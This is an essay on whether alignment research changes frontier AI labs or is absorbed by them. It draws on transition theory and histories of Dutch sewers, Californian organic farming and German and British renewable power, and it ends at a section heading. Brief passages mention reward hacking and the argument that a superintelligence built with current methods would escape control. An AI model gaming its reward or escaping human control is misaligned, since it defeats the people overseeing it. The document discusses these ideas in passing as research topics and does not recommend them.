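# Whether alignment research transforms frontier AI development or gets absorbed into it

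## How new practices reshape established industries or are taken over by them

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, especially as they grow more capable. Much of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies also sell access to their models and compete to build stronger ones, so their alignment researchers share chips with colleagues doing other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes three uses for those chips: serving customers, developing stronger models and making models safer. Each chip can do only one of these at a time. The paper's reference case gives 50 per cent of computing power to stronger models, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety, though these shares are modelling assumptions and don't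 describe any actual lab.

Suppose the researchers in the smallest group invent a technique that works. The lab may use it because it improves the product, and otherwise carry on as before. Or the technique may change what the lab tries to build, what it declines to release, or how fast it moves. The result is absorption if incumbents (the firms already established in an industry) adopt a method without changing their goals, selection criteria or pace, and transformation if adopting it changes any of the three.

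The question is much older than AI. Organic farmers, the first builders of wind turbines and doctors who wanted clean cities all faced established industries that could ignore them, copy them or change because of them. Researchers who study such episodes mostly use a framework called the multi-level perspective. Its best-known account of the possible outcomes is *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways* (Geels and Schot, 2007).

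### Niche, regime and landscape

A niche is a protected space where a small network develops something new before it can compete in the main market. New technologies tend to start out expensive and not very good, so ordinary customers would reject them. Subsidies, pilot projects or enthusiasts keep the work going. The people involved are often outsiders. They come and go, and they still disagree about what the technology should look like and who will want it.

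The regime is the established technologies, rules, firms, users and habits that keep an industry developing in the same direction. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had used the word more narrowly, for the routines that engineers in a field share. Sociologists widened it because policymakers, users and interest groups also steer technology. The rules include laws and standards, but also people's expectations of one another and their beliefs about which problems matter and where to look for solutions.

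Regimes are hard to change, mostly for reasons that involve no ill will. Engineers follow routines that keep them from noticing developments outside their focus. Firms have sunk money into machines, infrastructure and skills. Regulations and standards fit the existing technology, and users have arranged their lives around it. A recent textbook chapter, *The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions* (2026), adds that established products are cheap and good because firms have spent decades improving them at scale, and that incumbents lobby to keep rules that favour them.

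The landscape consists of outside conditions that actors cannot change in the short run. Some, like the climate, hardly change. Industrialisation takes decades, while wars and oil shocks arrive suddenly. Geels and Schot stress that these conditions affect an industry only when somebody notices a change and turns it into a demand.

### Timing and fit

Geels and Schot sort transitions by two criteria. One is timing: how mature is the niche when outside pressure reaches the regime? A crisis opens an opportunity, but if nobody has a working alternative at that moment the opportunity may close again. They give four signs that an innovation is ready to spread:

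- its developers have settled on a dominant design;
- powerful actors have joined its supporters;
- its price and performance have improved, and people strongly expect further improvement;
- it has won more than 5 per cent of the market, counting all the small markets where it sells.

The 5 per cent figure comes from research on how innovations spread, which suggests that adoption may start to sustain itself somewhere between 5 and 20 per cent. Geels and Schot offer the signs as reasonable proxies, but concede that readiness is partly subjective and that incumbents may judge it differently from the people in the niche.

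Their other criterion is the relation between the innovation and the regime. A competitive innovation is meant to replace the existing regime. A symbiotic innovation is one that incumbents can add on to solve their own problems, using skills they already have. *The enactment of socio-technical transition pathways* (Geels, Kern and colleagues, 2016) revises the typology by arguing that whether an innovation is symbiotic depends on how people set it up and what institutions they build around it, as well as on the technology. For example, the same wind turbine can belong to a farmers' cooperative or to a utility. People can therefore fight over whether an innovation ends up as an add-on or a rival.

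### The pathways

Geels and Schot expect no transition in an industry that faces no outside pressure, a state they call reproduction. Firms still compete, launch products and buy one another, but within stable rules and in predictable directions. Many small improvements of this kind can add up to large gains, so an industry can advance very quickly while still reproducing itself. Radical alternatives may exist in niches without coming into wider use.

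When an industry is under moderate pressure and new practices outside it are still immature, incumbents redirect their own work. Geels and Schot call this the transformation path. It depends heavily on outsiders, because insiders tend to neglect the harm their industry does to others. Social movements protest and lobby for tougher regulation, outside scientists criticise the technical details, and activists or small firms show that alternatives are possible. The incumbents survive, and the industry's new rules and practices grow out of the old ones.

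The worked example is the replacement of cesspools by sewers in Dutch cities. In the 1850s, doctors interested in hygiene found statistical correlations between infectious disease and filth, which came from overflowing cesspools and from waste that people dumped in streets and canals. The incumbents, city governments and their public works departments, played the problem down. They regarded health as each person's responsibility and wanted to keep taxes low for the middle classes, who made up most of the roughly 15 per cent of the population with a vote. They dredged some canals and used steam engines to pump in fresh water.

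Pressure grew in the 1870s and 1880s as industrialisation drew workers into slums without sanitation. Louis Pasteur's work on micro-organisms supplied a cause for the correlation the doctors had found, and the doctors allied themselves with engineers who could design alternatives. Several cities began collecting excrement, some in barrels and some by suction through underground pipes, and hoped to earn money by selling it as fertiliser. These schemes were too small to solve the problem. Cities turned to sewers only in the 1890s, when cleanliness had become widely valued and a broader franchise gave politicians a reason to care about working-class districts. The Hague put in sewers in 1893 and Amsterdam followed in 1914, some sixty years after the doctors' first findings.

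Builders already knew about bricks, pipes and pumps, and only had to learn details such as the right shape and slope for a sewer. Geels and Schot therefore class the sewer as closer to a symbiotic innovation than a competitive one, even though it replaced the cesspool. The bigger change was in what city governments thought their job was. This is transformation by the definition above, since the incumbents' goals changed, and it came about through an add-on.

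Geels and Schot use "transformation path" to mean one route of change, in which incumbents adjust under pressure while the industry's basic architecture stays in place. Transformation in the wider sense is an outcome that several routes can lead to. A firm can also follow their path and only absorb a new practice, if it adds a useful component and leaves most of its rules unchanged.

When the landscape changes too suddenly and on too many fronts for a regime to adjust, incumbents may lose faith in it and stop investing before any replacement is ready. Several half-developed alternatives then compete, perhaps for a long time, until a new regime forms around one of them. This pattern is called de-alignment and re-alignment. Geels and Schot illustrate it with American city transport around 1900, when horses gave way amid rapid urban growth and worries about dung in the streets. They admit that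 the example fits imperfectly. Electricity drove 16 per cent of street railways in 1890 and 97 per cent in 1902, so the electric tram won quickly, before losing to the car.

If strong pressure comes when a competitive innovation is mature, newcomers replace the incumbents, which Geels and Schot call technological substitution. British steamships began in small markets: inland waterways, harbour tugs and, from 1838, a government-subsidised mail service. Mass emigration to America created a larger market, and the Suez Canal, which sailing ships could not use, created another when it opened in 1869. Steam displaced sail between 1870 and 1890. Sailing-ship builders tried to compete by adding masts and enlarging hulls, but could not switch to iron and steam.

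According to the 2026 textbook chapter, transition researchers increasingly regard substitution, which is how most people picture technological change, as the exception, especially when a whole system changes. They now expect something closer to the remaining pathway, reconfiguration.

### Add-ons that later force deeper changes

Reconfiguration begins the same way as absorption. Incumbents adopt a symbiotic innovation to solve a local problem, for economic reasons, and leave most of their rules unchanged. Then they learn more about it, try combining it with other things, and find that it makes further changes possible or necessary. If outside pressure continues, enough of these steps can alter the industry's basic architecture.

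Geels and Schot illustrate this with the American factory. In the nineteenth century a steam engine drove a factory's machines through long rotating shafts, with belts and pulleys connecting them to each machine. The arrangement wasted energy in friction, and every machine had to stand where the shaft could reach it. Factories first used electricity for tasks peripheral to production, lighting and running fans to remove dust. In the early 1890s some industries, including clothing and printing, began to run machine tools on electric motors. Motors supplied 5 per cent of the power used in American industry by 1899 and 25 per cent by 1909.

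Once each machine had its own motor, engineers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along the shaft. Industrial engineers began campaigning for flow and efficient layout. Steel and reinforced concrete allowed larger buildings, and canners and meat packers had already worked out how to move materials continuously. Ford combined these elements, first at its Highland Park plant in 1913 and more fully at River Rouge in 1920. The result was mass production, which the people who bought electric fans to clear the dust had not planned.

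The 2016 revision describes the mechanism more generally. An add-on creates unintended problems or opportunities, which prompt further changes, and these lead to others. As this happens, people revise their beliefs and goals, and may start to lobby for different rules. Geels and colleagues cite Dutch greenhouse growers, who between 1960 and 1980 added gas heating, artificial lighting, automatic watering, new vegetable breeds and carbon dioxide fertilisation one after another, and ended up with a different kind of horticulture. The rules can also change gradually. Political scientists use the term layering when new rules are added to old ones without changing their logic, and conversion when existing policies are redirected to new goals. Layering may come first, with conversion following only later.

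Whether an add-on sets off a chain of changes depends partly on how tightly the parts of a system depend on one another. *Conceptualising Socio-Technical System Reconfiguration* (Geels and Turnheim, 2022) takes the distinction between tight and loose coupling from engineering. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one component triggers or requires changes in others. In a loosely coupled system, each component is a module that engineers can improve or swap without disturbing the rest. A method that fits neatly into an existing process is therefore easy to adopt, but for the same reason it is unlikely to force anything else to change.

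Established industries can also change the practices they adopt. When mainstream firms join a niche, they bring money and legitimacy, but the original aims may shrink. Geels and Turnheim use a borrowed phrase for this, the "price of success". Incumbents can also buy the newcomers, as large car companies did with some small makers of electric vehicles in the 1990s. The textbook chapter also notes a possible trade-off between speed and depth. The low-carbon innovations now spreading fastest, such as solar panels and electric cars, mostly do not require an overhaul of the systems they enter, while those that require people to live or farm differently have stayed small. The chapter suggests studying when quick changes in one part of a system lead to changes elsewhere, and spending less effort on repeating calls for deeper change.

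An industry that at first absorbs a new practice may still be transformed by it later. In *Disruption and low-carbon system transformation*, Geels distinguishes the speed of change from its size and argues that a long run of gradual changes can have transformative effects. An observer in 1895 would have correctly concluded that the old factory had absorbed electricity, but electricity went on to transform the factory.

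But the idea is easy to abuse. Geels and Schot chose examples of transitions that succeeded, and they say that nothing guarantees a new regime. They don't count the add-ons that remained add-ons, which may well be the great majority. When an add-on hasn't led to a new regime, a defender of the idea can always say that it hasn't done so yet, and no evidence can refute that. For the claim to be useful, its defender has to name the further adjustment that the add-on is supposed to cause, and say what is pushing incumbents towards it.

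### Objections to the framework

Critics had raised three main objections by the time Geels and Schot wrote, and the typology was partly a reply to them.

Frans Berkhout, Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling objected that it was unclear where a regime begins and ends. In electricity, an analyst might take the regime to be a single fuel, such as coal, or the entire system of production, distribution and use. A radical change in fuel may be only a change of inputs for the whole system. Geels and Schot answer that analysts must first define the object of study and only then apply the three levels. They add that a regime includes suppliers, customers and regulators as well as producers, so a change that affects only one group of firms does not count as a transition. This is sensible advice, but the analyst still chooses the object, and that choice can determine whether a change counts as a transition.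 For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. An analyst who takes the regime to be the way companies train chatbots will see RLHF as a transition, while one who takes it to be the race for more capable models may see an add-on.

Another complaint was that the framework neglects agency. Smith and his colleagues called it "overly functionalistic", with structures that seem to move by themselves and little room for people who choose, bargain and fight. Geels and Schot reply that rules exist only because people use them, and that people also make and alter them. The broad pattern covers fifty years or more, so it takes detailed case studies to show every quarrel. The 2016 paper concedes more. It says that the 2007 typology paid limited explicit attention to agency and institutions, and it rebuilds the pathways around who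 acts and which rules they manage to change. As a result, transitions can slip backwards, or from one pathway to another, when incumbents fight back.

The last of the three was a bias towards niches, the assumption that change always starts with outsiders and works its way up. Geels and Schot accept that some early work had this bias, since it held that nurturing a niche could bring about a transition. They present their pathways as the remedy, because in most of them the landscape or the incumbents drive much of the change. Fifteen years later, Geels and Turnheim still listed the bias among the limitations of the usual approach, and pointed out that incumbents also develop radical novelties in their own research laboratories.

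Geels admits that many scholars, himself included, use the idea of a landscape as a "garbage can concept" for both slow social trends and sudden shocks. The strength of an explanation that appeals to "outside pressure" therefore depends on how well it identifies who applied the pressure and how.

### Four questions for judging a case

The framework yields no score, but it does suggest what to ask about any practice that an industry has taken up.

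- What did the incumbents adopt, and what did they leave behind? People in a niche usually have both techniques and purposes, and the techniques travel more easily. When supermarkets took up practices from organic food in the 1990s, for example, they did not have to share the views of the activists who had pioneered them.
- Did goals or pace change? Geels and colleagues distinguish three depths at which a firm can reorient itself. The shallowest is its routines, then come its technical capabilities and market position, and deepest of all are its beliefs, mission and business model. The deeper layers are harder to move. A new procedure is weak evidence of transformation, and a product that the firm delayed or dropped is stronger.
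- Who can refuse? Dutch doctors could publish and protest, but they could not make a city build anything. It mattered a good deal that poorer residents gained the vote. Advice that managers are free to ignore differs from a veto, and a veto that managers can withdraw differs from one that a law protects.
- What outside pressure existed? Geels and Schot's reproduction pathway implies that incumbents left to themselves will keep to their course. If a firm changed under pressure, it also matters whether the change would last once the pressure eased.

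### Where the analogy with AI is weak

Geels and Schot wrote about sewers, ships and factories, so treating frontier AI development as a regime and alignment research as a niche is an analogy. One of these two comparisons is weaker than the other.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes AI as an emerging regime in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure shapes what models can do, and expected productivity gains from capable models draw in more finance. Sunk investment and dependent users both fit this description.

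The early history of alignment research also looks like that of a niche. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the wider field of AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about how a superintelligent system might threaten human existence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then turned such worries into a technical agenda. Its problems included reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. Methods for solving such problems are natural candidates for symbiotic innovations. But no lab can adopt Yudkowsky's own conclusion as an add-on, because he argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction.

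The main weakness of the distinction between niche and regime here is that alignment researchers helped to found and build the labs, so the two were never cleanly separate. *Concrete Problems* had six authors, including John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic. The labs also describe safety as part of their purpose. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, the company's published statement of principles, on the danger of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The same paper observes that the labs are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors, whatever their stated principles.

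This makes the question about goals harder to answer. The Dutch city governments were indifferent to the doctors' concerns at first, so a later change in their goals is easy to see. A lab that announced safety goals when it was founded has no such baseline. Its goals may look unchanged because alignment researchers never influenced them, or because the researchers influenced them at the start. Mission statements are consistent with either explanation. Decisions that required a sacrifice, such as holding back a release, giving up computing power, or not using a profitable training method, are better evidence.

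Other parts of the framework also fit AI development imperfectly. It is unclear what a 5 per cent market share would mean for a research field that sells nothing. The historical transitions took decades, while labs replace their models within months, so a cascade like the one that remade the factory might happen much faster, or the industry might change direction before it began. Labs also lobby governments and shape public opinion about AI, so part of their landscape is not fully external to them.

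## Organic farming: adopted by agribusiness, written into law

Organic farming offers a clear baseline that frontier labs lack. Its pioneers worked outside agribusiness and wrote down their goals before large companies took much interest.

California Certified Organic Farmers (CCOF) ran the first organic certification programme in the United States. It began in Santa Cruz in 1973 with about fifty farmers, whom the geographer Julie Guthman (2003) describes in *Fast food/organic food* as self-proclaimed hippies. Horton (2005), reviewing Guthman's book *Agrarian Dreams*, quotes the group's definition of organic farming as a system that "promotes and enhances biodiversity, biological cycles and soil biological activity" and buys in as little as possible. In practice that meant growing many crops, rotating them, and keeping the soil fertile with the farm's own nutrients, as well as avoiding synthetic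 chemicals. *Rethinking conventionalisation* (Nikol and Jansen, 2021) also lists the movement's social aims, which were to keep farms small, have growers and eaters deal directly with one another, and put people and the environment before profit.

### The conventionalisation thesis

Conventionalisation is the process by which organic farming takes on the methods and structure of the farming it set out to oppose. The debate about it goes back to *Consolidating the Commodity Chain* (1996), a working paper by Buck, Getz and Guthman that became the journal article *From Farm to Table* (1997). They interviewed more than seventy people in northern California's organic vegetable trade between October and December 1995, including growers, retailers and regulators.

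Their argument starts with the price premium. Pesticide scares in 1986 and 1989 led shoppers to seek out organic produce and pay extra for it. National organic sales grew by more than 20 per cent a year from 1989 to the mid-1990s. High profits attracted conventional firms, and some organic start-ups grew to resemble them. But growing vegetables is risky, because weather and prices are volatile and the produce rots. The larger companies therefore concentrated on the steps before and after growing, and contracted much of the growing out to weaker businesses.

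Buck and colleagues borrowed two terms for this from earlier work on industrial agriculture. Appropriation means that a firm takes over something farmers used to do themselves, such as making compost, and sells it to them as an input. Substitution originally meant replacing a farm product with an industrial one. In Guthman's later usage, it means that a growing share of the final price comes from post-harvest work such as washing, bagging and branding. The distinction isn't sharp, and the 1996 paper counts packing and processing as appropriation. In both cases, money that would have gone to the farm goes to somebody else.

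Price competition then affects even farms that have not changed. Once large mechanised growers started producing baby salad greens, many small farms could no longer make money on them and had to switch to another crop.

Land has a similar effect. A field can't produce certified crops until it has gone three years without prohibited substances, so land that already qualifies is worth more. One big conventional lettuce company bought two certified tracts instead of converting its own land. Land prices in California reflect the most valuable crop the land could grow. UC Santa Cruz's *First major study of organic farming in California yields surprises*, a summary of Guthman's book, explains that if organic crops earn more per acre, they can push up the cost of land, and that costlier land forces growers to farm it more intensively. Growers then find it harder to afford leaving a field under a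 soil-building crop for a season.

Buck and colleagues saw a "bifurcation" emerging, in which large operations would mass-produce a few profitable crops while small farms would survive by selling specialities to local buyers. Importantly, they claimed that the two groups are connected. A small grower may keep all the original principles and still face prices and rents that bigger competitors have set.

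### What happened to salad mix

Guthman's best worked example is cut organic baby greens. In 1981 Warren Weber, one of the original hippie farmers, began selling them to Alice Waters, whose Berkeley restaurant Chez Panisse was making fresh local ingredients fashionable. Other chefs copied Waters, and upmarket shops were soon charging more than $12 a pound for them.

Myra and Drew Goodman, two graduates of the University of California at Santa Cruz, had been selling berries and lettuce to the same restaurants. In 1986 their company, Earthbound Farms, began selling washed greens in resealable bags to supermarkets. Todd Koons, a former Chez Panisse chef, then contracted out each ingredient of the mix to a different grower. Marketers liked to use conventional growers for this work, whom they considered more reliable.

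The farming changed along with the contracts. A grower who supplies one ingredient tends to plant only that ingredient. Baby greens grow fast enough for several crops a year, and growers fed them with soluble nitrogen such as Chilean nitrate. The organic rules allowed this, although Chilean nitrate kills soil micro-organisms and can pollute groundwater. Production moved between California, Arizona and Mexico with the seasons. The workers were mostly immigrants, as on conventional farms, and some growers had them weed with short-handled hoes. California would have banned the practice if the organic and ornamental flower industries had not lobbied against the ban late in the process.

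Within five years the retail price of salad mix fell to $4 a pound, which drove many early growers out of the market. After 61 people fell ill from contaminated bags, tighter safety checks raised costs again, and only large producers could spread those costs over enough sales. Earthbound merged with conventional vegetable companies and by 2001 had 7,000 acres in organic production. Eventually major producers began selling non-organic salad mix under other brand names, because the price no longer justified the trouble of certification.

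Guthman said in UC Santa Cruz's *Organic agriculture at a crossroads* that "a lot of the growth has come from within", so corporate takeover is the wrong description of much of it. Earthbound, for example, came out of the movement and recruited conventional growers because it wanted more professionalism than the pioneers of the 1970s could offer.

### From a principle to a list of inputs

CCOF wanted to define organic farming because sellers were beginning to make all sorts of claims about their produce, and honest growers wanted to stop fraud. But any definition has to settle awkward cases, such as whether farmers may use sulphur and strychnine, which both occur naturally, and whether manure is organic if the cattle received hormones and antibiotics. Buck and colleagues mention a fertiliser blended from Norwegian kelp, Texan bat guano and Iowan bone meal. The ingredients are all natural,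 but much of the blend was hauled a very long way.

California passed an organic food law in 1990, with a list of permitted materials and compulsory registration but no routine inspection. Congress passed a national law the same year. After a decade of argument over the standards, full compliance became compulsory in October 2002, and growers selling more than $5,000 a year had to be certified by an accredited body. The arguments were partly commercial, because established certifiers depended on their reputation for strictness and feared a weaker national standard. One of their competitors wanted to "take the religion out of certification" and make it more like getting a driving licence.

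Horton sets CCOF's early definition beside the federal one, which describes organic farming as "a production system managed in accordance with the Act and regulations". The contrast is a little unfair, because the federal definition also mentions cycling resources and conserving biodiversity. Shennan, Krupnik and colleagues note in *Organic and Conventional Agriculture* (2017) that organic farms must rotate their crops. The broad aims remain in the written requirements, but Guthman complains that the rules concentrate on materials and deal much less with how a farm works.

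Inspectors can check a farm's materials by reading invoices and looking at the bags in a shed, and two inspectors will usually agree about what they found. They might never agree on whether a farm maintains "ecological harmony", another phrase from CCOF's definition. Once the label depends on the list of materials, a grower can qualify by replacing each forbidden input with a permitted one and leaving the rest of the farm alone, which critics call input substitution. Growers who did more than the list required got the same label and had higher costs. Aims that nobody had turned into a rule, such as decent wages for farmworkers, dropped out. Safety benchmarks for AI carry a similar risk, since they also turn a broad aim into something that outsiders can score.

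Still, the movement could hardly have done without a standard, because a buyer in Texas can't visit a farm in Santa Cruz and so can't rely on the kind of trust that neighbours have in each other. Buck and colleagues found that registration and certification, though confusing, had raised consumers' confidence and helped the sector grow.

Legal definitions can exclude the people who started a practice, as happened in the Philippines. MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists that began in 1985 in opposition to chemical-intensive rice growing, uses a system in which farmers inspect one another. The Organic Agriculture Act of 2010, which followed years of lobbying by the organic movement, recognised only outside certifiers, whom most small farmers could not afford. The government temporarily accepted peer inspection until April 2016. According to Nikol and Jansen, farmers in such schemes then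 had to avoid the word "organic" until legislators recognised the schemes in 2020.

### How far the figures support the thesis

Guthman followed the 1995 interviews with a larger study in 1997 and 1998, conducting more than 150 semi-structured interviews with growers in several regions of California. Some growers farmed only organically, and others also farmed conventionally. About a fifth had grown organic salad mix at some point.

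Klonsky, Tourte and colleagues (2002) analysed state registration records for the same years in *A Statistical Picture of California's Organic Agriculture*. In 1997–98 California had 1,533 registered organic farms with total sales of $158 million. Half the farms had five acres or less and sold under $8,000 worth of produce. Less than 2 per cent of farms had sales above $1 million, but they took more than half the revenue. Their true share of revenue was probably higher, since some of the largest growers reported no more than $5 million, the maximum on the state's form.

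These numbers confirm that a few large growers dominated sales, but they are weaker evidence that agribusiness caused this concentration. An earlier analysis of the state's records, *Vegetables, fruits and nuts account for 95% of organic sales in California* (1996), found that the largest 7 per cent of farms already took three-quarters of sales in 1992–93. The smallest farms were not necessarily run by people committed to the movement, either. Klonsky and colleagues think that many belonged to part-timers supplementing another income. Each year, an average of 342 growers registered for the first time and 293 left. Sales have remained concentrated. In 2016, UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture division, reported that 22 per cent of the state's organic growers received 94 per cent of sales.

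Guthman (2000), in *Raising organic*, assessed how closely Californian growers followed ecological methods. Small and wholly organic farms differed from large and mixed ones, but almost all of the growers fell well short of the ideal. Most of the variation depended on the crop and on whether a good non-chemical remedy existed for its pests and diseases.

### The argument over two camps

Critics focused on bifurcation, which Buck and colleagues had mentioned only in passing. Ika Darnhofer and colleagues argued in 2010 that researchers should judge farms by how well their practices follow the principles of organic farming, rather than by their structure, because a large, specialised farm may look after its soil well and a small one may depend on purchased sprays. Guthman's survey of practices gives their argument some support. But somebody has to interpret the principles, the same problem that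 led certifiers to write lists.

Stewart Lockie and Darren Halpin, who studied Australian agriculture, disputed that organic growers fall into two camps. They found that organic and conventional farmers differed in motivation only by degree. Large organic farms were mostly large because they raised livestock or grain, which need more land than vegetables. They also pointed out that farmers' markets and local food networks kept growing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the movement was collapsing.

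According to Nikol and Jansen, Guthman acknowledged in 2014 that agribusiness had not gradually emptied "organic" of its meaning, even in California. In a later chapter, *The (continuing) paradox of the organic label*, she gives examples that don't fit a division into good small farms and bad large ones. Earthbound began on two acres and came to control more than 50,000. Lakeside Organic Gardens converted from conventional methods and grew from 55 acres to more than 1,700, and Guthman counts its owners among the growers who took up complex ecological practices. She now distinguishes farmers by whom they sell to. Those who grow to order for big shippers and processors specialise in whatever the buyer wants, while those who sell independently, mostly in local and regional markets, tend to grow more crops in more complex rotations.

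Nikol and Jansen think that even this version doesn't fit the Philippines, where they distinguish four trajectories:

- large exporters with international certification;
- commercial family farms, which the government's organic programme promotes and which rely on purchased organic inputs;
- smallholders who eat part of their harvest and sell the surplus locally;
- the poorest farmers, who use organic methods to save money and also depend on other work.

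Even so, they defend the core of Guthman's analysis. They argue that her critics show that organic farms vary, but explain the variety too readily by farmers' values and too little by land, labour and prices. They give an example from their own fieldwork in the village of Dao. After a typhoon buried rice fields in 2008, some farmers resorted to synthetic fertiliser and stopped taking part in the custom of working one another's land. The custom collapsed, and neighbours who had been growing rice organically could no longer find the labour it required. Hiring workers cost more than buying chemicals, so they switched to chemicals too. No agribusiness was involved, but some farmers' choices had raised the cost of organic farming for others.

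The strong thesis, that agribusiness drives out or corrupts everyone else, has failed. The weaker claim, that large entrants change conditions for all growers, has better support. The salad-mix prices are good evidence for it, though they concern one unusually fashionable product in one state.

### What changed in conventional farming

Most of this debate concerns what agribusiness did to organic farming, and there is little evidence that organic farming changed agribusiness in turn.

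Guthman's chapter puts American organic food sales at $43.3 billion in 2015, nearly 5 per cent of all food sales. OPN's *State of Organic Produce 2024*, a trade report, gives organic fruit and vegetables 12 per cent of retail produce sales. Certified organic cropland and pasture, however, made up only 0.64 per cent of American farmland in 2011. Higher prices explain part of the gap between sales and land, but processing and imports explain more.

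California is the country's largest organic producer, with 39 per cent of national organic farm sales in 2022 (USDA 2024). CDFA's *2023-2024 California Agricultural Organics Report* shows the state's organic sales rising from $9.7 billion in 2019 to $11.8 billion in 2023, while organic land shrank by 13 per cent to 1.78 million acres. The sales total combines growers, handlers and processors, so it may count the same lettuce more than once, and inflation accounts for much of the rise. In 2004 many experts expected organic farms to occupy as much as 20 per cent of the state's cropland by 2024, but the organic share of acreage was 3 per cent when Guthman wrote her later chapter.

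Growth came mainly from existing organic farms getting bigger. Between 1992 and 2009, the number of organic vegetable growers in California rose by 60 per cent and their acreage by 423 per cent, so the average farm grew from 37 acres to 120. About a third of the state's organic operations also farmed conventionally. Several of these growers told Guthman that they would gladly grow more organic crops if buyers paid enough. One had tried it more than twenty years earlier but gave up because he couldn't get the contract prices he wanted. Growers like these are a fairly pure case of absorption, because they have added organic methods without changing how they decide what to grow.

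Supermarkets, further along the supply chain, took up organic practices without the activists' outlook, an example Geels and Schot draw from Adrian Smith's work. Guthman's history shows how much the niche had to adjust to make that possible. Conventional supermarket chains took only an inconsistent interest in small farms, which produced low volumes and an unpredictable mix of crops, but they could sell a uniform bag of salad all year round. Bagged salad was also one thing conventional producers did learn from organic ones.

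The label itself limited any further effect. Certification requires firms to keep organic produce apart from conventional produce at every stage, so a company that goes into organic food runs a separate line and leaves its main business unchanged. In Geels and Turnheim's terms, the two lines are loosely coupled. The price premium also works against wider adoption, because growers earn it only while organic food is scarce, which gives those already certified a reason to keep others out.

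Some of the change was real. In 1971 Earl Butz, the US agriculture secretary, equated a return to organic farming with mass starvation, while in 2012 a later secretary, Tom Vilsack, called it essential to reviving rural America. Shennan and colleagues find that organic yields are between 5 and 34 per cent lower, but they also find considerable evidence of environmental benefits, so even a farm that meets only the minimum standard may do some good. But *Organic farmers face persistent barriers to adopting diversification practices*, based on interviews with lettuce growers and advisers on California's Central Coast, reports that these practices are rare in many regions even among organic farmers. An industry leader once joked that salad mix had done more to reduce pesticide use in California than all the campaigning for pesticide reform, but Guthman notes that pesticide use in the state rose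 dramatically in the 1990s.

The law that the organic movement won regulates the use of the word "organic". Farmers who don't want to use the label can ignore the law, and nearly all do. But many of the growers in Guthman's study went organic because they feared that the government would ban the pesticides they relied on. Her own proposals would also reach farms that have no use for the label. She would ban pesticides, end subsidies for conventional agriculture and pay farmers to grow food sustainably.

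## Renewable power in Germany and Britain

Organic standards left conventional farmers free to carry on as before, but from 1990 German law obliged established utilities to buy power from outside competitors. Britain supported much the same technologies, mainly wind, solar and biomass, but on terms that suited large companies.

Geels and colleagues compare the two countries from 1990 to 2014. Over that period, renewables grew from 3.6 to 26.2 per cent of electricity generation in Germany and from 1.9 to 19.1 per cent in Britain. They classify the German case as substitution by newcomers and the British one as transformation by incumbents.

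### How outsiders came to build German wind and solar power

In 1990 nine large utilities dominated German electricity, each with its own territory, and they had little interest in wind. Farmers, environmentally minded citizens and some smaller utilities put up the early turbines. Many of the citizens opposed nuclear power, especially after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and wanted to show there was an alternative. *Akteurs- und Netzwerkanalyse der Bürgerenergie in Deutschland* (Biallowons and Philipp, 2026) describes the "citizens' wind parks" of the 1990s, mostly in northern Germany, in which local people bought shares. A farmer or a few neighbours often started these projects.

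These people needed a buyer for their electricity. Members of parliament tried and failed to pass a support law in 1987, 1988 and 1989. They succeeded in 1990, partly because the government was preoccupied with reunification and expected the law to help only a few hundred megawatts of hydropower. As late as 1994, the environment minister, Angela Merkel, thought it unlikely that renewables would ever supply more than 4 per cent of Germany's electricity.

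The Feed-in Law obliged utilities to connect renewable plants to the grid and buy their output, at 90 per cent of the retail price according to Wesche and Hendriks (2026) in *Understanding Sustainability Transitions*. Plants more than a quarter owned by a public utility did not qualify, so the law favoured outsiders by design. In 2000 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens replaced it with the Renewable Energy Act, which guaranteed a fixed payment, called a feed-in tariff, for twenty years. Less mature technologies received higher rates, and consumers covered the cost through a surcharge on their bills.

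An invented example shows why the guarantee matters so much to an outsider. Suppose ten farmers want a turbine that costs €1 million and generates 2 million kilowatt-hours a year. They have €200,000 and must borrow the rest. Each year they must pay €40,000 for upkeep and about €77,000 to repay the loan over fifteen years at 5 per cent interest. They therefore need about €117,000 a year, or just under 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. With a guaranteed 8 cents, the turbine earns €160,000 in a year of normal wind, and a bank can see that they will be able to repay.

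Suppose the farmers have to sell at a market price that also averages 8 cents but swings between 5 and 11. In a year at 5 cents, the turbine earns €100,000 and they can't pay the bank. Two or three such years in a row could bankrupt them, even though the turbine would have been profitable over its lifetime. The bank will probably refuse the loan or ask for more savings than they have. A utility could still build the same turbine, because it can cover a bad year with income from its other power stations. The guarantee is therefore worth more to the farmers than to the utility, even if it doesn't raise the average price.

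Geels and colleagues reproduce a survey of who owned German renewable capacity in 2010. The figures are percentages of the installed capacity of each technology:

| Owner | Wind | Solar | Biogas | Other biomass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 51.5 | 39.3 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Farmers | 1.8 | 21.2 | 71.5 | 0 |
| Project developers | 21.3 | 8.3 | 13.1 | 6.9 |
| Banks and funds | 15.5 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
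| Industry | 2.3 | 19.2 | 0.1 | 41.5 |
| Municipal utilities | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 24.3 |
| Four largest utilities | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Others | 2.2 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 12.7 |

By then, mergers had reduced the nine big utilities to four: RWE, E.ON, Vattenfall and EnBW. They generated 90 per cent of all German power in 2004, but only 6.5 per cent of the country's renewable power in 2010. Cooperatives were also spreading, and official registers listed 754 of them in 2012. *Bürgerenergie im Revier*, a study of citizens' energy projects, puts their membership at about 200,000. Most of the farmers who went into biogas after 2006 did so because the tariff was attractive and food prices were low, not out of idealism.

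### The utilities' losses

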